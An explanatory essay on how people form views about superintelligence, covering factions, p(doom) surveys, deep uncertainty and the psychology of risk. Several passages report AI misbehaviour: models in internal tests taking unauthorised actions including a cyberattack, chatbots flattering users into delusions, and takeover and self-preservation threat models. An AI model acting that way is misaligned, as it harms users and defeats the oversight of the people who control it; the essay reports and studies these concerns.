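# Strong opinions about superintelligence: how people form and defend them, and how to reason under deep uncertainty

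## What is disputed, who holds which view, and what deep uncertainty means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet. The leading AI companies are working towards it, and people who know the same facts about that work disagree about what would happen if they succeeded. Some expect human extinction, while others expect an end to most poverty and disease. Others expect gradual change, like that brought by electricity, and a further group thinks the whole idea is a sales pitch. Governments have to decide whether to ban the technology, regulate it or remove barriers to it before anyone can prove who is right.

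The worst outcome in the dispute is an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates existential risks from catastrophic ones by whether humanity could recover. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's population, but it was not existential because Europe recovered. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be existential even if it killed far fewer people.

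A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 10% would consider nine-to-one odds fair for a bet on it. A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, though people differ on exactly which event they mean and over what period. AI researchers discussed these numbers among themselves for years. The wider public noticed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

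### The separate claims

AI risk involves at least five separate propositions, though people often argue about it as though it were one. Two people can agree on four of them and still reach very different conclusions.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams groups three claims under the name "superintelligence perspective". The first is that within a few years, AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, and each improvement will speed up the next. The second is that this loop will quickly produce superintelligence. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, with perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade. Williams doubts this perspective, partly because predictions of unprecedented change start from low odds. But Williams also points out that each claim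 combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale, and that the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale. A person can believe that AI will take over more and more of AI research and will one day surpass human ability, and still expect the process to take fifty years.

By December 2026, AI had already advanced considerably. Williams notes that the length of software task that leading systems can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes skilled people, has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019, it doubled about every seven months. During 2026, AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. They also produced a computer-checked proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November, a mathematician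 at Anthropic, working with Claude, solved another by proving the Riemann hypothesis. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, judged that Anthropic's models had improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. Developers did not always keep control of their models. In internal tests at Anthropic and OpenAI, models took actions that nobody had authorised, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

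Researchers disagreed about the speed of all this well before those results. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 299 of them judged the argument that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Twenty-nine percent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be right, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% leaned against it. Others were asked to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a median chance of 10% that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of that point, and 60% within thirty.

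Whether people could control such a system is a separate question. Specialists call the technical side of it alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without better alignment than it has now. Christiano added that in that event "most people could die", a weaker claim than the prediction about control.

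Whether humans control AI does not settle whether the result is good or bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the reinforcement learning methods behind many AI systems, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI replaced humans as the final form of intelligent life. Conversely, an AI that obeys perfectly can still help someone who wants to create a plague, or a government that wants to rule forever.

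People who expect powerful AI soon need not think disaster is likely, because these are separate claims. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a spring 2026 survey that asked three groups when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions) and 2037 among the public. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, notes that in a 2022 forecasting exercise superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% to extinction from AI by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3%. The comparison is loose because these were different panels in different years, but it does show that people can believe in fast progress without greatly fearing extinction.

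### Who holds which view

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think superintelligence will lead to catastrophe by default. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that companies "grow" AI instead of building it. Engineers understand how the parts of a television fit together, but they make a language model by training it on enormous amounts of text until it predicts well, and nobody can work out its aims from the numbers that result. A Vox article on the book, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, gives the example of chatbots that flattered users into delusions. Nobody had trained them to do so, and they continued after the companies tried to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if developers cannot reliably give a weak system the aims they intend, they will also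 fail with a superintelligence, which will then pursue some other aim and have the power to achieve it.

There would also be no second attempt. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task with bridge building, which humanity has practised thousands of times. Engineers generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Neither man is hostile to the technology itself. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle and wants superintelligence eventually. Their view depends most on the claim that whatever people learn by correcting today's weaker models will not carry over to the first model able to overpower humanity. Many researchers who accept that AI is dangerous reject that claim.

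Those researchers mostly belong to a second camp, which thinks superintelligence could bring both vast benefits and serious risk. Its best-known scientists are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) explain the reasoning in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Once machines can do all valuable work, output could grow about as fast as computing power accumulates, which has historically been 20–30% a year, or roughly ten times as fast as the world economy has grown. But competing firms and states would hand more and more decisions to such machines, and people might never get those decisions back. Whether the result is abundance or extinction would then depend on the machines' aims at that point. Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity should spend far more on making AI safe, and perhaps refrain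 from building it if the risk will not go to zero. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, belongs to the same camp but thinks careful people should build it first. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the factions by the news agency AFP, lists both Amodei and Yudkowsky as "doomers", although Yudkowsky wants to stop the kind of AI development that Amodei's company does.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold that AI is a normal technology, a category in which they include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a method from making useful products, and both from adoption, which is slow. Even after a model passes a medical exam, hospitals have to test it, insure it, retrain staff and find out where it fails, all of which takes time. In their view, this gives society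 time to notice problems and correct them with familiar tools such as audits, liability, security and redundancy, and strengthening those tools will do more good than preparing for one decisive moment. The view is weakest where adoption doesn't depend on slow institutions. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the same day, and METR's finding about Anthropic concerns that case more than it does hospitals. Williams counts Narayanan among the "responsible" sceptics, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has also debated the question with the blogger Scott Alexander.

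Accelerationists see delay as the greater danger. They argue that people die every year for lack of better medicine, cheaper energy and faster science, and that these deaths get no official scrutiny. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen likens deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented to a form of murder. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs the trade-off more carefully in a paper on when to build superintelligence. Accelerationists also suspect large companies of using safety rules to crush rivals, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warns that small firms cannot absorb the cost of regulation. The argument about lives lost to delay mainly persuades people who already think the danger is small. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can accept that delaying AI would delay better medicine and still want to wait.

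A fifth group thinks superintelligence is the wrong subject. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that companies sell text-producing software as a mind, and that people who predict paradise and people who predict doom both help sell it by exaggerating what it can do. Meanwhile, they say, the harm falls on workers, people under automated surveillance and anyone who needs reliable information. James O'Sullivan, writing in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025, treats talk of superintelligence as a bid for power, in which those who claim to be building a godlike machine also claim the right to decide everyone's future. The charge that the systems merely imitate competence is now hard to reconcile with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The charge about who gains from the talk does not depend on what the systems can do, and many different people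 make it. When Anthropic's alignment lead confirmed Coxon's warning weeks before the company was due to sell shares, many people called that marketing too. Because a profitable warning can still be true, the charge is a reason to check a claim rather than reject it.

### The spread of estimates

Published figures for p(doom) cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Where available, the table gives the speaker's own words or a close report of them.

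| Who | Figure | Event | Time span or condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | "doom", not specified | none given | Grey and Segerie |
| Nate Soares, 2025 | "above 95 percent" | everyone dies | if someone builds superintelligence | *The AI doomers are not making an argument* |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction | within a year of roughly human-level AI | *Making Sense of the Death Race* |
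| Dario Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | none given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic, September 2026 | "greater than 10 percent" | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" | Nolan |
| Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio | below 0.01% | "doom", not specified | none given | Grey and Segerie |

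The figures for Yampolskiy and LeCun, at the two ends of the table, are the least reliable. They come from a list that Grey and Segerie compiled from other lists, without dates or definitions, so they show little more than each person's general position. Sources also report different figures for the same person. Grey and Segerie list Elon Musk at 10–30%, while Axios reports him going "as high as 20%". One source puts Yudkowsky at 95% or more, and another puts him at 99.5%.

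Journalists choose which individuals to quote. The usual source for the views of the wider profession is the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offered each $50, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A version limited to the next 100 years had the same median and a mean of 14.4%. A version that specified human inability to control AI as the cause had a median of 10% and a mean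 of 19.4%.

The mean was three times the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026) shows in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%. The views of optimists and pessimists also overlapped. In the full results, Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. More than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

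The three medians are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction through AI by any route. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave the higher median. Respondents evidently did not derive their answers from a worked-out model, since a change of wording moved the median from 5% to 10%. The dates had a similar problem. The pooled forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better than humans by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

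Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized headlines that reported the survey's 5% as a finding about the world. Another concern is that worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that 95% of those who started reached the last page, and that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. That is a good answer, but only for the median. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* raises a different objection. It draws on a survey of over 4,000 researchers that asked an open question about what worried them most about AI, and it concludes that existential threat was not the main concern. The results are compatible, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about deepfakes,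 and 86% of those AI Impacts asked considered false information a substantial or extreme concern.

The survey is now best read as history. Its respondents answered in October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. For all but six of 39 listed tasks, they gave AI at least even odds of success within ten years. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of the six, and AI did it in three years. Grace presented the numbers only as rough estimates. The survey did refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously, and that finding has held up better than the numbers.

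Kauk put the general question, word for word, to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers gave. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Anyone who asks a chatbot for its p(doom) probably gets a blend of human opinions that doesn't show how much people disagree.

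### Why the numbers do not line up

Two people who both say 10% may mean different things, partly because they may be estimating different events. Hubinger spoke of the death of all humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio as saying in 2023 that there was a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", which could leave survivors. Amodei, in another interview, gave 10 to 25% to something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In a 2023 post, Christiano gave separate probabilities for three events: 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly spoiled its future in that time. Of these, Grey and Segerie's list includes only the 46%.

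The estimates also cover different time spans. In *Fortune*, Nolan describes Hubinger's figure as close to the 10% for loss of control in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which asked nearly the same questions a year earlier. But Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while the survey question had no deadline. A 10% risk in every decade would add up to about 65% over a century. Few people expect the risk to be that steady, since many think the danger peaks around the arrival of superintelligence, but the calculation shows how much the time span can matter.

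Then there are conditions. Soares's 95% applies if somebody builds superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner, who take p(doom) to mean extinction within this century, write the conditional version separately as p(doom|TAI), where TAI stands for transformative AI, able to do all economically valuable work. For catastrophes that come through superintelligence, the two kinds of figure connect like this:

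P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe if someone builds it)

Suppose one person sees a 10% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 90% chance that it kills everyone if it is built. Multiplying these gives a p(doom) of 9%. Another person sees a 95% chance that someone builds it and a 10% chance of disaster if so, which gives 9.5%. Their p(doom) is almost the same, but they disagree about how hard AI is to build, how hard it is to control, and probably what to do now.

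Finally, answers depend on who is asked and what they think the question assumes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event was asked nearly the same general question as the 2023 researchers, with an added remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded". Before the talks, the audience's median answer was in the 40 to 60% band. These people had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, so they were not a random sample, and AI had advanced for two years between the polls. Nobody can tell how much of the gap between the two groups' answers comes from the audience, the added wording or the news about AI.

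### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Better definitions would remove some of this confusion but not the disagreement, because of the kind of ignorance involved. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight proposed reserving "risk" for cases in which people know the odds and "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can measure them. Economists still call the second kind Knightian uncertainty.

Rolling a die is a simple example of risk. Everyone agrees that a die has six faces and that a fair one has a one-in-six chance of landing on each. Anyone who doubts those odds can roll the die six hundred times and count the results.

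A new drug that no human has yet taken is a case of Knightian uncertainty. Its makers can list the outcomes that matter: the drug could cure, do nothing, harm or kill. But they have no human data on the drug from which to estimate the odds. Earlier drugs of the same family give them a rough guide, and they agree with doctors and regulators that the way to learn more is to run a trial. After a trial with a few hundred volunteers, the uncertainty has shrunk to something close to risk, where the odds are known. If the drug fails, the makers drop it and try another.

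The dispute over superintelligence involves deep uncertainty, which means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or how to value the outcomes. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation defined the idea in roughly this way in 2003, with long-range policy in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares reason from the way companies train AI systems, Narayanan and Kapoor from the spread of earlier inventions, and Growiec and Prettner from equations of economic growth, and there is no agreed test for choosing among them. The probabilities people give range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. People also value the outcomes differently. Sutton is fairly calm about the prospect of humanity being replaced, while most people are not, and accelerationists count the deaths that delay would cause, which others leave out. Researchers also cannot run the kind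 of trial used in medicine. They can study weaker systems, but people disagree about how much those reveal about a superintelligence, and a full-scale test could itself cause the catastrophe people fear if it went wrong.

People can still give a probability under deep uncertainty, but the same number can be more or less well supported. The 10% chance of rolling a seven on a ten-sided die follows from the die's shape, and a thousand more throws wouldn't change it. A 10% chance of extinction can be, as Axios puts it, shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which Legg perhaps expressed more frankly as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." One good argument or one bad month of test results could reasonably double or halve that estimate.

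## Recognising what shapes an opinion before the arguments are weighed

If one good argument can double a person's estimate, a film, party loyalty or a salary can probably do the same. Most people had some feeling about AI before they read anything about alignment. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied where such feelings come from, mostly with older technologies such as nuclear power. Their findings apply to people who dread superintelligence, look forward to it or think it is nonsense.

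### Dread, liking and what comes to mind

The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, deadly and controllable each was. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for much of the variation. A hazard arouses dread when it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on people without their consent. It is unfamiliar when it is new, invisible or poorly understood. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier ordinary people judged it, often with little regard for how many people it killed. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it twentieth.

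Superintelligence has nearly every quality on Slovic's list. People would probably dread it whether the danger was large or tiny, so widespread dread is weak evidence of how large the danger is. But Slovic did not treat the public as simply mistaken. Experts mostly counted yearly deaths, while ordinary people also cared whether a hazard could kill many people at once. Past deaths can't measure the risk of a technology nobody has built. Familiarity can also mislead. Someone who uses a chatbot every day to edit emails knows AI as voluntary, controllable and slightly dull, and may feel the same way about a future system with none of those qualities.

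People also use their overall liking for a thing as a shortcut to judging it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were large tended to judge the risks smaller, although the text didn't mention risk.

Something similar seems to happen with AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Sophie Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 American and Canadian adults, which found four sets of beliefs about AI's economic effects. Supporters of AI expected it to help workers and lower prices. People who saw it as a threat expected it to replace workers and harm consumers. Yet a firm that replaces workers with cheaper machines can often charge less,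 so at least some people should expect both job losses and low prices. Someone who expects only good effects or only bad ones is probably relying partly on a general like or dislike of AI.

Many people do judge AI's harms and benefits separately. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Among hopeful people, a liking for AI can take the form of trust in its intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, describes an unspoken assumption that more capable systems will also be more moral, and argues that greater intelligence need not make them so.

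Vivid examples shape opinions because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. In Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a Minnesota truck driver, Ron Theusch, brings up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". He worries most about losing work, and he describes that with an image too, of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

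Availability can also make people complacent. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites an argument that people neglect new kinds of risk and very large catastrophes because they have no memory of anything like human extinction. Accelerationists similarly complain that people overlook the harm done by delay, because a patient who dies when a cure comes ten years late looks like any other patient, and films aren't made about such deaths.

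Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing even though it makes the story less likely to be true. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would break off. Both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone, yet the second group gave the higher probability. Detail has the same effect on accounts of how AI kills everyone by 2030, how it cures cancer by 2030, or how the AI bubble bursts.

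Other stories fail to persuade people because they sound absurd. Dismissing strange claims is usually sensible, since most of them are false and nobody has time to examine them all. The habit works badly when the world is changing quickly. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later a team in Chicago was running a nuclear reactor.

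Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts what they found implausible in short texts about AI. One complained of “the usual dramatic narrativization of events”. Another pointed out that trends do not continue forever, and that if computer chips kept shrinking, their transistors would eventually be smaller than physics allows. The second objection is an argument that someone can check, whereas the first is about how the story sounds. People can likewise reject promises of an end to ageing because they sound absurd or because of an argument that can be checked. Among people who talk about superintelligence all day, the idea that nothing much will happen may be what sounds absurd.

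### Judging very large losses

Feelings respond poorly to numbers. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. People seemed to picture one oil-soaked bird and decide what to pay based on that image.

Schubert and colleagues used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to study how people judge human extinction. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who picks the second thinks extinction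 is uniquely bad, presumably because it also ends humanity's future.

Some participants read altered versions in which the victims were zebras, or the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Others read a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future, or read that this future would be wonderful. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected.

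| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 students and 71 people who had named existential risk as their most important cause. Among the general public, answers to every altered version differed clearly from answers to the plain one, except for the sterilisation version in the American sample. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and respondents on average rated preventing it as more important to fund than other areas of government such as education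 and health care.

The mistake here, if it is one, differs from the one in the bird experiment. Eighty percent of humanity is four times as many people as the remaining 20%, so someone who counts only the dead should pick the first 80%. Most participants may have been quite sensitive to numbers but left out the future. A short reminder roughly doubled the share who took it into account. Experiments can't settle whether people ought to do so, because that is an ethical question.

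The results help explain why two people with the same p(doom) can differ so much in how urgent they think the problem is. They also make it harder to divide people into the hopeful and the worried, because someone who expects superintelligence to bring paradise has more to lose. Among the 183 Americans, those who expected a better future tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51 (1 is a perfect match).

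### Worldview, party and religion

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people choose which dangers to worry about according to the kind of society they want. Egalitarians, who distrust wealth and rank, readily believe that industry is endangering everyone. Individualists suspect that talk of danger is an excuse for regulation. People who value hierarchy trust the authorities to manage technology and worry more about disorder.

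Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues tested a version of this theory on nanotechnology in 2009, when few Americans knew anything about it. Opinions differed little by worldview among people who received no information, but people who read the same balanced account of risks and benefits split as the theory predicts. People of each worldview can find something to object to in the case of superintelligence. Egalitarians see a few rich companies gambling with everyone's lives, individualists see a proposed worldwide ban, and people who value hierarchy see machines that no authority can command.

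For several years, American party politics had little effect on general attitudes to AI. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Clearer Thinking, which makes tools for better reasoning, found in October 2025 that political alignment did not predict overall concern. The demographic factors in its model together explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

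The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' concern about AI widened in 2026. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too fast. In late September, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said so in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, Ortutay and Sanders report. That same month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The polls used different questions and methods, so comparing them gives only an approximate measure of how much the gap changed. Large majorities still agree on some things. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

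Opinion on extinction is similarly split, and the history of the split is clearer. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Both groups had lived through the same three years of AI progress. Perhaps only liberals responded to it, or perhaps they were responding to something else, such as President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down. The polls cannot separate these explanations. Who gives a warning may also matter. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tried to persuade people by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

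Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was, since a person who puts it at 1% can still be very concerned. When the pollsters made people choose, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI doing it. Few polls cover superintelligence specifically. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the issue, asked about expert-level and superhuman AI and found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove it safe.

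Religious people tend to be warier of AI in general. *God or the Machine?* (2026) found that, in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. A second study, of 411 religious Americans, linked stronger religiosity to seeing AI as a threat. This may be partly because religious people believe that God created humans in his image and are averse to “playing God”. Neither study measured beliefs about extinction, and a religious person could dislike AI while trusting that God would not let it end the world.

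### When an opinion becomes a moral conviction

Moralisation turns a preference or a practical judgement into a matter of right and wrong, which makes the opinion much less dependent on facts about costs and benefits. Someone who avoids meat because it is expensive will eat it when the price falls, but a lower price will not persuade someone who thinks killing animals is wrong.

The most detailed evidence that this happens with AI comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. They first looked for moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as those about genetically modified food and vaccines, and the amount jumped after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

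The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about particular applications, including AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed each one outright, depending on the application. Most opponents showed signs of moral conviction, saying that they would keep their view even if the AI proved beneficial, that the amount of use made no difference, and that their objection applied everywhere. Attitudes to the different applications were so closely related that a single underlying score described them best; someone who moralised AI art, for example, tended to moralise AI legal advice too. Yet these people usually gave practical reasons for their opposition.

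Finally, the team invited participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, for a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. Participants whose earlier moralisation score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) used AI 42% less.

The delay makes this good evidence that the attitudes last and predict behaviour. It does not prove that moral conviction causes the avoidance, since people who merely find AI unpleasant might score higher and also use it less. The question about benefits also has a weakness, because a respondent who cannot believe that AI art would ever be beneficial may ignore the premise and repeat the objection.

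The study also covered everyday applications, not superintelligence. Its main test gives some surprising results when applied to superintelligence. Yudkowsky would drop his opposition if someone solved alignment, so by this test his view is not moralised, however fierce it sounds. A person who would object even to a perfectly safe superintelligence, on the grounds that nobody has the right to build humanity's successor, does hold a moralised view. So would an accelerationist who called delay murder whatever the risk.

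Moral arguments can moralise an issue. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, ran experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans, who read arguments against crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. Arguments about harm, liberty or fairness turned readers against the technology and made their attitudes more moral. The third experiment also measured willingness to compromise, which these arguments reduced. Arguments about cost and inefficiency also persuaded people, but left their attitudes less moralised. A campaigner who calls AI companies reckless gamblers may therefore gain supporters who later reject a workable compromise.

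None of this makes moral conviction a mistake in itself. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), lead researcher Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that moralising AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is. Opponents of slavery, for example, saw it as a moral question, and a better estimate of the price of cotton should not have changed their minds.

### Knowing the arguments

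Some people may be calm about superintelligence because they have never heard the case for worrying. In the best-known attempt to test this among specialists, Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

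Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue certain subgoals whatever their final goal. For example, staying switched on helps a system achieve almost any goal. Only 21% said they knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

The respondents who knew least about these ideas worried least. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, meaning that one answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

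Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which would mean that learning about it raises concern. But it could also be that people who are already worried seek out the research, while unworried people ignore it. The sample fits this second explanation well, since most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey and had therefore already chosen to work on the problem.

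Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four texts, assigned at random: an essay by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. If knowledge raises concern, the warnings should have had some effect. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario had no more effect than the other texts. With only 87 people left at that stage, or about 22 per text, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

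Other evidence counts against ignorance as the main explanation. In AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey, people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median chance of extinction as everyone else. The most worried people in Field's sample also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so sceptics can blame their opponents' views on ignorance too. Most of the sample agreed about what matters, with 77% thinking that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They disagreed more about how AI would behave, including whether it would develop a drive to preserve itself.

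### Money, careers and status

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that people can benefit from predicting catastrophe. Large companies can use fear to win regulations that burden their competitors. Founders can impress investors, who may infer that a technology able to destroy the world is worth a great deal. Politicians can present themselves as saviours, and consultants can sell help with the new rules. Ng also describes a slower process, in which someone gives a mild warning, enjoys the attention, gives a stronger warning and then feels obliged to stay consistent.

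The same reasoning applies to developers who play down the danger. A person whose salary, shares and reputation depend on building superintelligence has an incentive to believe that it will be safe, or at least safer in the right hands. Investors who call for acceleration often own part of what they want to accelerate. People who dismiss superintelligence can also have interests at stake. A professor who has spent thirty years on a rival approach to AI may welcome the claim that language models are overrated, and books that debunk AI sell, as do books that predict doom.

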